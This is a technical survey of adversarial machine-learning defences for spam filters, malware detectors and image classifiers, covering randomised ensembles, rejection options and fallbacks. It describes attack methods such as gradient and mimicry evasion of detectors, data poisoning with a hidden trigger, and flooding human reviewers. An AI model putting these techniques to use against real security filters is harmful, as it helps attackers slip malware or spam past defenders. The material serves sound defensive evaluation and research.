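Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008) proposed choosing a classifier at random to hide the decision rule. Their spammer weighs gain against cost, as in their 2009 study. Suppose a delivered email is again worth 5, and evasion costs 3 against filter A and 6 against the stricter filter B. A spammer who knows which filter is in use evades A but not B. If the spammer knows only that A and B are equally likely, altering the email to evade A works half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5, while altering it to evade B always works, for a loss of 1. The spammer does best to send the email unaltered, and both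 filters catch it.

They tested the idea on SpamAssassin with 100 sets of weights, each learned from a random sample of 1,000 emails. Without an attack, the filter missed 0.97 percent of spam on average. It missed 19.55 percent when the spammer knew which set was in use, and 11.21 percent when the spammer knew only the 100 sets and that each was equally likely to be used. The false positive rate was 0.69 percent throughout, because the spammer altered only spam.

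The 19.55 percent is an average over the 100 filters, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points. The randomised result is more than three standard deviations lower, so few if any of the filters would have done as well alone. But the spammer was penalised for every change and had one attempt with no feedback. An attacker who can make any change up to a fixed limit without penalty has no reason to stay below that limit. The study also simulated the attack by lowering the test scores directly, without rewriting any emails.

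### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, make a more general case for randomness. They treat classification as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. They prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture has a lower worst-case error, after subtracting the penalty. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the original.

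In their illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 points, and adversarial training cuts this to 7. With the mixture, six of the original eight attacks succeed only half the time and the other two still always succeed, but three new attacks also succeed half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5, or 6.5. The proof does not establish how large the improvement will be in general, and it assumes that the attacker does not randomise.

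Pinot and colleagues' practical version, boosted adversarial training (BAT), uses two networks. The first gets standard adversarial training. The second trains only on images altered to fool the first, and is chosen 20 percent of the time. They reported 55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, against 42 percent for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40 and 26 percent. The attack accounted for the randomness by averaging over the two networks, weighted by their probability of being chosen, which was the recommended way to test a randomised defence.

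### Why that attack was too weak

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that averaging the members' gradients can point an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose two linear classifiers respond to perpendicular directions, an input is at distance 1 from each threshold, and the attacker can move it by up to 1.2. Moving it straight towards one threshold fools that classifier, which gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of success. The averaged gradient points between the two directions, so following it moves the input only 0.85 towards each threshold and fools neither classifier. If the gradients are equal and opposite, they cancel and the input does not move. Training methods that push members' gradients apart can therefore make a randomised ensemble look robust when it is not.

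A more thorough search does not correct this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the averaging attack ten random starts, the measured accuracy of a BAT pair rose from 61.1 to almost 63 percent, because the change with the highest average loss may fool fewer members than another change.

Their attack, ARC ("attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It approximates each network as linear near the current image and finds the shortest path across its decision boundary. It then extends the existing change in that direction far enough to fool the network, and shrinks the result to fit the limit. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that for two-class linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a successful change if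 one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

They retrained BAT pairs with several kinds of network. The table gives robust accuracy for four of them, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, or 4 out of 255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Data and network | Single network | Pair, averaging attack | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
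| CIFAR-10, larger network | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The single networks faced a standard gradient attack instead of ARC, which could bias the comparison against the pairs. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each network and used ARC throughout, using the first network alone always gave the best result.

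Simple arithmetic would have been enough to rule out a robust accuracy of 61 percent for the small CIFAR-10 pair. The first network answered about 90 percent of the time, and attackers could fool it on at least 54.3 percent of images. The second has no robustness, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag's later work. An attacker can target the first network on those images and the second on the rest, and so succeed at least 0.9 × 54.3 + 0.1 × 45.7, or about 53 percent of the time. The pair's robust accuracy could therefore be at most about 47 percent.

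The mean-member bound guarantees about 0.9 × 45.7, or 41 percent. ARC's result is practically at this minimum, so the random draw gave the pair almost no protection. (It is slightly below 41 because the odds are rounded and the two attacks differ.)

Another test used three networks trained with DVERGE, each about 87 percent accurate on images altered to fool the others. Choosing among them at random gave 43.4 percent accuracy under the averaging attack and 14.9 percent under ARC. A change that fooled one network rarely fooled the others, but ARC could usually find one that fooled several.

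### When randomising helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when two members benefit from a random choice. Let e₁ and e₂ be their worst-case errors, and let D be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. At equal odds, the ensemble's error is

(e₁ + e₂ − D)/2

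This is lower than the better member's error only if D is greater than the difference between e₁ and e₂. Otherwise the designer should use the better member alone. No other odds can improve on these two options.

For example, suppose the members have robust accuracies of 50 and 40 percent. If D is 20 percent, the ensemble's error is (50 + 60 − 20)/2, or 45 percent, so its robust accuracy is 55 percent. If D is only 5 percent, its robust accuracy is 47.5 percent, which is lower than the better member's. Randomising works best when the members are about equally robust, but BAT pairs a fairly robust network with one that has no robustness.

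Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if n members have the same error e, no choice of odds for picking each member can bring the ensemble's error below e/n. Their training method, BARRE, is designed to approach such limits by keeping every network fairly robust. It trains the first network against attacks in the usual way. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and is trained on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself, while the algorithm adjusts the odds.

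Under ARC, five small networks reached 47.4 percent on CIFAR-10, against 42.0 percent for one. Four larger networks reached 52.1 percent, against 48.7 percent for one. These are real gains over a single model that uses the same amount of computation per image, though a better attack could reduce them. Most of the improvement did not depend on BARRE, since random choice among networks that had been adversarially trained separately reached 45.8 and 51.4 percent. All these results are far below the theoretical limit, which would be about 88 percent for five networks as robust as the single small one.

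A leading averaging method also reached 52.2 percent with four of the larger networks, but it ran all four on every image. Choosing one network at random for each image gave nearly the same robustness with a quarter of the computation.

The saving matters because, with only two classes, randomness is never necessary for robustness. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that every randomised classifier then has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well. If each member of an ensemble is equally likely to be chosen, the counterpart can be a rule that requires a fixed number of members to flag an input. Suppose that after the best attack, m of the n members still flag a malicious input. A random member catches it with probability m/n. If the designer instead picks a number k from 1 to n at random and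 requires at least k flags, the ensemble catches the input whenever k is at most m, which also has probability m/n. The same holds for legitimate inputs. Since the counting rules match the random choice on average, at least one of them must do at least as well.

When no change fools both members, the any-flag rule catches every malicious input and the all-flag rule catches none under attack. Choosing a member at random catches 50 percent, the average of the two. However, the argument adds false positives and false negatives together, so the rule with the fewest total errors may have more false positives than the random choice, and a designer with a fixed false positive rate may not be able to use that rule.

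This result does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, who showed how to improve on a given classifier by adding another, because the deterministic counterpart usually differs from both. The two-class argument does not carry over directly to image sets with ten or a hundred classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) notes that theory has mostly dealt with two classes, and uses graph theory to study what happens with more.

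### Repeated queries

All these figures assume the attacker gets one attempt per input. If the ensemble catches an altered input with probability p and draws a new member each time, it catches N identical attempts in a row with probability pᴺ, as *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out. At p = 0.5, the chance of stopping five attempts is about 3 percent. If a weak member answers only one time in ten, an attacker who can fool it has a 90 percent chance of success within 22 attempts.

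An attacker with unlimited attempts needs to fool only one member, so the attack radius is the smallest of the members' radii, as under the all-flag rule. This radius is the relevant measure when the attacker needs only one success, such as getting one malicious file into a company. A spammer who sends millions of emails cares more about the share that gets through, which the mean-member bound describes.

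Repetition also helps the attacker gather information. In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, an attacker who repeated each probe and discarded those with inconsistent answers evaded a randomised defence 16.7 percent more often. *PopSkipJump* (2021) presents an attack that needs only the final labels and is designed for classifiers with random outputs, including answers drawn from a set of classifiers.

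A designer can make the random choice depend on the input, so that the same input always gets the same member. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against people who copy a model by querying it, uses fixed seeds so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. In an ensemble, this stops an attacker from reaching other members by repeating the same input, but the attacker might still get a new draw by changing an unimportant pixel or adding a space.

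### A random subset of members

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) draw several members at random for each query and add up their predicted probabilities. They built ten members from different sets of features, trained them on data with added noise, and used about a third of them at a time. They tested the ensemble on 600 synthetic examples with ten features.

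Their attack succeeded every time against a single SVM, 35.63 percent of the time against the ensemble without random selection, and 32.49 percent with it. Random selection therefore accounts for only about three percentage points of the improvement, or fewer than 20 inputs even if they attacked all 600. It had a clearer effect on the number of queries, which was higher than for the single SVM in 78 percent of cases with random selection and 66 percent without it.

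The attacker did not adapt to the randomness. The attack repeatedly halves the distance between an input the classifier flags and one it accepts, on the assumption that the same input always gets the same label. A single random choice of member can send the search into the wrong half, and it may then fail even though a small successful change exists. The paper's attacker can send unlimited queries in principle, but the experiments include no attack that repeats a query and takes the most common answer, or that estimates how often each input gets through. Such an attack would need more queries and could remove the three-point gain.

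## What rejection can add and what it costs

When a classifier can reject inputs and send them to a fallback, an attacker needs an altered input that the classifier both mislabels and accepts.

An attack that doesn't account for rejection can make it look more effective than it is. If the attack only lowers the score of the correct class, it may stop at an input that the classifier rejects, even when a slightly larger change would produce an error that the classifier accepts. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) therefore designed an attack that also raises the score of the strongest wrong class, excluding the reject option, so that the search moves toward accepted errors.

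### How to count a rejection

Suppose an attacker alters 100 inputs. The classifier labels 60 correctly, rejects 25, and accepts 15 with the wrong label. Its accuracy on these inputs depends on how the evaluator treats the rejections:

| Treatment of rejections | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | (60 + 25)/100 | 85% |
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60/75 | 80% |

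*GAT* (2019), which presents a method for detecting altered images, counts every rejection of an altered input as a success. This suits a mail filter that blocks whatever it rejects, but not a self-driving car, which still needs the speed limit after rejecting a picture of the sign. A designer can often raise the third figure just by rejecting more inputs, so it means little without the share of inputs accepted, which is 75 percent here. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that evaluators consider the two together.

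The value of the 25 rejections depends on the fallback. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, express the performance of the whole system as

u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback

where a is the share of inputs rejected, and the other two terms measure how well the classifier and the fallback perform. If human reviewers decide 90 percent of the rejected inputs correctly, the system in the example gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 82.5 percent, right. A perfect fallback would bring this to 85 percent and a useless one to 60 percent.

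If rejections count as failures, even the 60 percent accuracy in the example may be an overestimate. The attacker there was trying to cause errors that the classifier would accept. An attacker who is satisfied with a rejection might also get the classifier to reject some of the 60 inputs it labelled correctly. An evaluation therefore needs a separate attack for each way of counting rejections.

Another approach gives each rejection a fixed penalty c and each wrong label a penalty of 1. The total penalty in the example is then 15 + 25c. Suppose the classifier would have mislabelled 10 of the 25 rejected inputs if forced to choose. Without rejection it would have made 25 errors, so rejection is worthwhile only if c is below 0.4. *ATRO* (2020) points out that with two classes there is no reason to reject once c reaches one half, since a random guess is right half the time. If c is zero, the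 classifier can reject every input without penalty.

This calculation also shows that it makes more sense to reject the inputs a classifier would get wrong than to reject every input an attacker has altered, as many methods try to do. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained classifiers label more than half of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

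### Ordinary and altered inputs

A classifier that rejects every input never outputs a wrong label, so evaluators must count rejections of ordinary inputs separately. These rejections inconvenience legitimate users even when nobody attacks, but rejecting an input that an attacker has altered may prevent a successful attack.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a rejecting classifier as robust on an input at distance d if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every altered version within d, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered input therefore counts as a failure.

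Even Tramèr's definition can hide a serious weakness, because it lets the classifier reject an input after the slightest change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CCAT, an existing method, tested on handwritten digits. CCAT rejected only 1.82 percent of ordinary digits. By that definition, it was robust on 75.5 percent of digits against changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. But a change of at most 0.02 per pixel could trigger a rejection for 99.3 percent of the digits. When rejections after such small changes counted as failures, CCAT's robust accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

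Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting robustness as a curve, with α varying from 0 to 1. If attacks can change an input by at most ε, a rejection counts as a failure when the change is no larger than αε and as acceptable when it is larger. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's definition, and α = 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, which counts every rejection as a failure. A designer can then use the part of the curve that suits the application.

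The choice of measure also affects how an attack appears to progress. In Crecchi and colleagues' tests, the rejecting classifiers' measured accuracy rose at first as the changes to the images grew, because the classifiers rejected many slightly altered images and each rejection counted as correct. The paper also reports the rejection rate, and subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share of images labelled correctly.

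### Rejection can double the distance

Suppose a filter gives each email a single score and flags it if the score is at least 0. Malicious emails score 1 or more, and legitimate ones score −1 or less. An attacker has to lower a malicious email's score by more than 1 to get it past the filter.

If the filter rejects every email with a score between −1 and 1, the attacker has to lower the malicious email's score from 1 to −1 to get it accepted as legitimate. This doubles the required change to 2, but even the slightest drop in the email's score now triggers a rejection. With a narrower band, from −0.5 to 0.5, the attacker has to lower the score by just over 0.5 to trigger a rejection and by 1.5 to get the email accepted.

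Tramèr proves that this doubling is the most that rejection can achieve in general. If computing time does not matter, a classifier with rejection can be robust at distance d on a given share of inputs exactly when a classifier without rejection can be robust at d/2 on the same share. The proof shows how to turn either kind of classifier into the other.

A rejecting classifier that is robust at distance d on an input x can be used to build a classifier that never rejects. The new classifier first runs the rejecting classifier on the altered input z. If the rejecting classifier accepts z, the new classifier returns the label that the rejecting classifier gives z. Otherwise, it searches within d/2 of z for a point that the rejecting classifier accepts and returns that point's label. If there is no such point, it guesses.

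The rejecting classifier correctly labels every point it accepts within d of x. Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most d/2 to reach z. If the classifier accepts z, its label is therefore correct. If it rejects z, the search will find an accepted point, because x itself lies within d/2 of z. The search may find some other point w first, but w is at most d/2 from z and therefore at most d from x, so its label is also correct.

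The other direction starts with a classifier that never rejects and is robust at d/2 on x. The rejecting classifier built from it accepts an input only if the original gives the same label to every point within d/2 of that input. It accepts x and labels it correctly, because the original gives the correct label everywhere within d/2 of x.

If the attacker moves x by up to d to reach z, the point halfway between them lies within d/2 of both. The original classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is close to x. If the new classifier accepts z, all points within d/2 of z share one label. The midpoint is one of them, so z has the correct label too. The attacker can therefore at most cause the new classifier to reject z, not to accept it with a wrong label.

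Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but its second half requires a point midway between two inputs. If distance is the number of changed words and d is 3, no email is within 1.5 words of two emails that differ by three words, so the argument fails. It works for even values of d. The first half requires the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two inputs is at most the sum of their distances to any third input. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that place a patch over part of an image, because two small patches in opposite corners may fit only inside a single patch that covers the whole image.

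The first construction never lowers ordinary accuracy, since it copies every label that the rejecting classifier gives. The second rejects any ordinary input that is too close to an input with a different label, so its ordinary accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

A classifier that gains robustness through rejection can fail on many unaltered images. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier was robust on 59 percent of images when an attacker could change each colour value by 10 out of 255, and on 44 percent when the limit was 13. Adding rejection by the second method would make it robust on 59 percent at a limit of 20, compared with at most 44 percent for the classifier alone. But the new classifier would also reject or mislabel 41 percent of unaltered images.

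### Implausibly strong claims

The theorem offers a quick check on claims about detecting attacks, by comparing them with the best known result for ordinary classification at half the distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. One paper claimed a robust accuracy of 75 percent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance. This implies a classifier without rejection that reaches 75 percent at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent.

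Another detector supposedly kept at least 74 percent accuracy on handwritten digits altered by a distance of 8.9. That is much farther than the average distance from one digit image to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often replace one digit with another. As Biggio and Roli note, no learning algorithm can recognise an altered input whose features are indistinguishable from those of another class.

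The theorem does not prove that the 12 claims are false, but most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to defeat ten detection methods, and many of the defences it examined failed even against attackers unaware of them.

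### What computing time leaves open

The search in the first construction is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are as many as 9³⁰⁷² images to check. A practical rejecting classifier could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally robust practical classifier without rejection.

Tramèr doubts that this explains the strong claims. Adversarial training can already make a classifier robust on all of CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. More training data seems to help, while nobody has yet found a way to do this with more computation. The argument is reasonable but rests on experience with current methods, and Tramèr leaves open whether a fast conversion exists.

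Certified results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one rejecting classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation distance of 8/255, while the best certified classifier without rejection had 39% at 4/255. The rejecting classifier is fast enough to use, so rejection can be a practical way to gain the extra distance.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues developed a fast approximation of the second construction. Their method searches for a nearby image that the network labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. The search takes a few gradient steps instead of checking every nearby image. On CIFAR-10, they set the search distance so that the method rejected about 5 percent of the ordinary images that the network labelled correctly.

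Under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, this method had a robust accuracy of 56.7 percent by Tramèr's definition. Rejecting images on which the same kind of network had low confidence gave 50.0 percent, with ordinary images rejected at the same rate. Some of the attacks were designed to fool both the network and the search, but a better attack could still reduce the gain. The method did worse than simple confidence thresholds in one test on handwritten digits, where the measure substantially penalized rejecting moderately altered images.

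### The review load

If a system handles a million inputs a day and rejects 1 percent of them, reviewers receive 10,000 cases. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take about 83 hours, which requires 11 people working eight-hour days. At two minutes each, they require 42 people.

Most of these cases will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the million inputs are malicious and the system rejects a quarter of them, as in the earlier example, along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewers then see 250 malicious inputs among 10,240 cases, or about one in 41. Reviewers who rarely find a malicious input may start to approve cases without looking closely.

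An attacker can also overload the reviewers. Sending 10,000 extra inputs that the system will reject increases its traffic by only 1 percent but doubles the review load. Once the queue is full, the operator has to either approve inputs unchecked, which lets attacks through, or block or delay them, which harms legitimate users.

Triggering a rejection usually takes less effort than causing an accepted error. If an ensemble accepts an email only when all its members agree, and the members' attack radii are again 1, 2 and 4 changed words, one change is enough to make the members disagree and trigger a rejection, while an accepted error takes at least four.

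### Attacks that aim for rejection

Security researchers distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, such as getting malware past a detector, from attacks on its availability to legitimate users. Lorenz and colleagues studied attacks on availability in systems that accept a prediction only if they can certify it. They calculate the average cost per input as

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback

because every input goes through the model first. They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model costs 1 unit, the total is 11 units when the system rejects 1 percent of inputs, and 1,001 when it rejects all of them.

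To block other people's inputs directly, the attacker needs some way to alter them. In one of Lorenz and colleagues' examples, an app store sends every app it cannot certify to human reviewers. The attacker poisons the public data used to train the store's malware detector, then hides a trigger in a code library that many developers use. Harmless apps that include the library all go to manual review, which delays new releases and updates.

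In a poisoning test on handwritten digits, researchers added a small white square to some images, gave them random labels, and mixed them into the training data at a rate of 1 percent. The network could not learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its predictions on them became too uncertain to certify.

Without poisoning, an ordinary network's predictions were certifiably robust to changes of up to 0.02 per pixel on 88.3 percent of test images with the square. Poisoning cut this to 15.6 percent in the main experiment and 3.5 percent in a separate test that varied the amount of poison. On images without the square, the certified share fell by only about one point, so an ordinary evaluation would probably miss the attack. Three existing defences against hidden triggers helped little.

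Unlike the others, one network whose training had emphasised certified robustness against changes of up to 0.05 still gave certifiable predictions on 93.6 percent of the images with the square. But networks trained this way labelled only 8.8 percent of such images correctly on average. A certificate does not show that the label is right, so the attack on availability compromised integrity instead.

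Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must handle the system's full load, which rules out human review for many large services. They also suggest looking for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a rejection. A slower model is a cheaper fallback than a person, but attackers can overload it too. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that exhaust computing resources and defences that limit the work a system does for each request.

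Later work has treated forced rejection as a goal in its own right. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for industrial machines that hands suspicious sensor readings to a human planner. The operator can limit the expected share of ordinary readings handed over, and in tests on engine data the monitor handed over 2.7 percent against a limit of 5 percent. The proof that this limit holds covers only ordinary readings, so it does not limit how many readings an attacker can force the planner to check.

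Some systems choose among several fallbacks, such as different experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter an input so that the system sends it to an unsuitable expert or to one the attacker chose.

The operator may also abuse rejection. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a dishonest institution can make its model uncertain about a chosen group of people without making it less accurate for everyone else. A lender, for example, could use this uncertainty as an excuse to refuse applicants from one neighbourhood. The paper proposes detecting artificial uncertainty by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

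## Rejection by disagreement and by distance from the training data

Rejecting inputs helps only if the system can identify which of its answers are unreliable. An ensemble can reject inputs on which its members disagree. It can also reject inputs that are far from all the examples in its training data.

### Turning votes into an uncertain outcome

PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, describes each file by 202 features of its structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects. A random forest then scores the file by the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the detector normally flags any file that scores above 50 percent.

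Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, added a third outcome. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the trees' mutual agreement is

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|

A is 1 when every tree votes the same way and 0 when the votes split evenly. The detector returns "uncertain" when A falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. At that threshold, it classifies a file as harmless if at most 25 percent of the trees vote "malicious", as malicious if at least 75 percent do, and as uncertain otherwise. If 60 percent vote "malicious", for example, A is 0.2 and the result is "uncertain".

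The method relies on the trees mostly agreeing on files that resemble the training examples and extrapolating differently to unfamiliar ones. They extrapolate differently because each tree learned from different files and features. Smutz and Stavrou compared 25 trees on nine kinds of attack and found that almost every tree did better than the forest's average on some kinds and worse on others, so there was no small group of reliable trees to use instead of the whole forest.

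Two versions of PDFrate were tested on 100,000 files from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The version trained on more than 100,000 files was uncertain about 0.46 percent of the harmless files and detected every malicious one with high agreement. The version trained on 10,000 files was uncertain about 1.6 percent of the harmless files.

Reviewing such files can also improve the detector. In a separate set of 10,000 files, the smaller version labelled 200 as uncertain or malicious. Adding those 200 to its training data, with correct labels, helped almost as much as adding all 10,000. Either way, the share of harmless files accepted with high agreement rose from 98.3 to 99.8 percent.

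### Mimicry attacks on PDFrate

Other researchers had already built a tool, Mimicus, to evade PDFrate. It adds fake structural elements that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts, so that a malicious file's features move closer to those of a harmless one. It imitates several harmless files and keeps the version that scores lowest on a local imitation of the detector. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files got past the smaller version of PDFrate:

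| What the attacker knew | Passed with a 50 percent threshold | Passed with the uncertain range |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 |
| Features and learning algorithm | 85 | 7 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 |
| All three | 95 | 33 |

An operator who blocks every uncertain file in effect lowers the threshold from 50 to 25 percent. On the network files, this raises the share of harmless files blocked from 0.24 to 1.66 percent. The drop from 95 successful attacks to 33 is large relative to that increase, but a single classifier with a lower threshold would also catch more attacks. The uncertain outcome is most useful when the operator can do something better with those files than block them, such as run a slower analysis.

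A wider uncertain range stops more attacks. When the larger version treated scores between 10 and 90 percent as uncertain, it stopped all 100 files from an attacker who knew the features and the learning algorithm, but it was also uncertain about 1.27 percent of harmless files.

Mimicus does not search every possible change, so a better attack might reach a low score more often. Smutz and Stavrou considered gradient attacks impractical against random forests because their decision boundaries are complex. But the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues developed for tree ensembles needs no gradient, and an attacker could adapt it to look for any required share of votes. Building a working PDF with the resulting features would be harder, because changing one of PDFrate's features often changes others.

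Disagreement does not help when the features contain no trace of the attack. In one test, attackers hid an entire malicious PDF inside a harmless one, in a compressed part that PDFrate does not unpack. The features described only the harmless outer file, so most trees agreed on the wrong answer. This attack got past the larger version 81 times in 100. Both versions easily detected the hidden file once it was extracted. Two other ways of hiding malicious content in harmless PDFs left some traces, and none of those files got past the larger version.

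Smutz and Stavrou also applied the method to Drebin, the Android malware detector, after replacing its linear SVM with a random forest. They left one malware family at a time out of the training data. On average, the forest labelled 83 percent of the missing family as uncertain or malicious, while the SVM flagged 51 percent. However, the forest also labelled 4.9 percent of harmless apps as uncertain or malicious, while the SVM flagged about 1 percent, so part of the gain comes from flagging more apps of every kind.

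### Why the SVM members needed different features

The same idea did not work with every ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs and tested them on files from a gradient attack that had been effective against a single SVM, which gave the files an average probability of only 8.9 percent of being malicious.

The ensemble caught none of the attacks when every member used all the features but learned from a different random part of the training files, whether that part was an eighth or half of the files. The members probably relied on the same features in much the same way, so an attack on one worked on nearly all of them.

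Giving each member a random part of the features worked much better, but only with the right number of features. The table counts an attack as caught if the ensemble labels it uncertain or malicious, and each figure is out of 100 files:

| Share of features per member | Harmless files accepted | Attacks caught, features known | Attacks caught, features and training data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 99 |
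| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

With 10 percent of the features, each member uses about 20. An attacker who imitates harmless files in only some features may evade the members that rely on those features but not the rest. With 25 features per member, this protection almost disappeared. Smutz and Stavrou chose the best setting using the same attacks they report results for, so 10 percent may not be the best setting for other attacks or detectors.

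The paper concludes that random feature subsets make gradient attacks infeasible because there is no longer a single decision boundary to attack, but its experiment does not establish this. The attackers crafted their files against a single SVM and never targeted the ensemble, so the results measure only how well the attack transfers. An attacker who knew the ensemble's members could follow the gradient of their average score.

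### Making every member agree on the wrong answer

*Adversarial Example Defenses* tested attacks of this kind on three image classifiers that reject suspicious inputs. Each attack was designed to find the smallest change that caused an error without triggering a rejection. The experiments used up to 100 correctly classified images from each collection. Changes were measured by straight-line distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

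Feature squeezing runs one network on an image, a copy with fewer colours, and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system rejects the image if the network's predicted probabilities differ too much between any two of the three versions. Its developers reported that it told altered images from ordinary ones with 99.74 percent accuracy, but the attacks they used to alter the images were not designed to evade the defence.

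The adaptive attack followed the combined gradient for the original and smoothed versions. Reducing the colours leaves no useful gradient, so the attackers simply checked that version as the search went on. They succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the change needed:

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
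| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with rejection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, fooling the full system required changes 23 percent larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the full system appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction alone missed some smaller changes that would have worked. An image that passes the full check will usually fool the network in its reduced-colour version too.

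All three versions share a weakness because they go through the same network. If a change is strong enough to survive both kinds of squeezing, the network gives the same wrong answer three times and the system does not reject the input.

The "specialists+1" ensemble has more varied members. For handwritten digits, it combines a generalist, which chooses among all ten digits, with 20 specialists. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often confuse it with, and another covers the rest. The ensemble assigns full confidence to an answer only if the generalist and every specialist that covers that digit choose it. A system can reject low-confidence answers.

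Each pair of specialists divides the ten digits between them, so exactly one member of each pair covers any given digit. To make the ensemble read a 3 as an 8, an attacker has to fool the generalist and the ten specialists that cover 8. The other ten specialists do not affect whether the ensemble is fully confident in an 8. A single change could fool all eleven members that matter, and the attack made them agree unanimously on every image.

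The average change was 2.50, 81 percent larger than for a single classifier. The ensemble may account for only part of this increase, because attacks on it had to produce a randomly chosen digit, while the attack on the single classifier apparently only had to cause an error. Changes toward digits commonly confused with the original averaged only 1.86, although the designers had chosen the specialists with those confusions in mind.

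The third system combined detectors that different researchers had developed separately. One network learned to recognise altered images, another learned to recognise them from the classifier's internal layers, and a third detector estimated how common an image's final-layer features were in the training data. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The attackers evaded all three at once by searching for an image that kept the highest of the three scores below its threshold. Evading the detectors raised the average change to an image from 0.11 for the undefended classifier to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

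Attacks on either of the two trained networks also fooled the third detector more than 90 percent of the time, so the third detector added little protection. Attacks on one trained network fooled the other only about half the time. The other network would therefore have caught many of these attacks, but a joint search could find changes that fooled both.

### Regions without training examples

A system can also check directly whether an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the legitimate emails in a collection contain at most one suspicious word and between 5 and 15 words typical of business mail, while the spam contains three to six suspicious words and at most two business words. A filter that flags an email when its suspicious words outnumber its business words gets every example right. But it also accepts an email with five suspicious words and 40 business words, although no legitimate email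 in the collection resembles it.

Ordinary two-class training doesn't train the filter to flag such an email. It reduces errors on the training examples, and a region without examples adds no errors whichever label the filter gives it. With many features, these regions are vast. A filter that checks for 500 words has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations of present and absent words, and even millions of emails contain almost none of them.

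A one-class classifier trained on legitimate mail would flag the email with 40 business words because the email is so unusual. But this classifier learns nothing from known spam, so it tends to make more mistakes when nobody attacks.

### The one-and-a-half-class system

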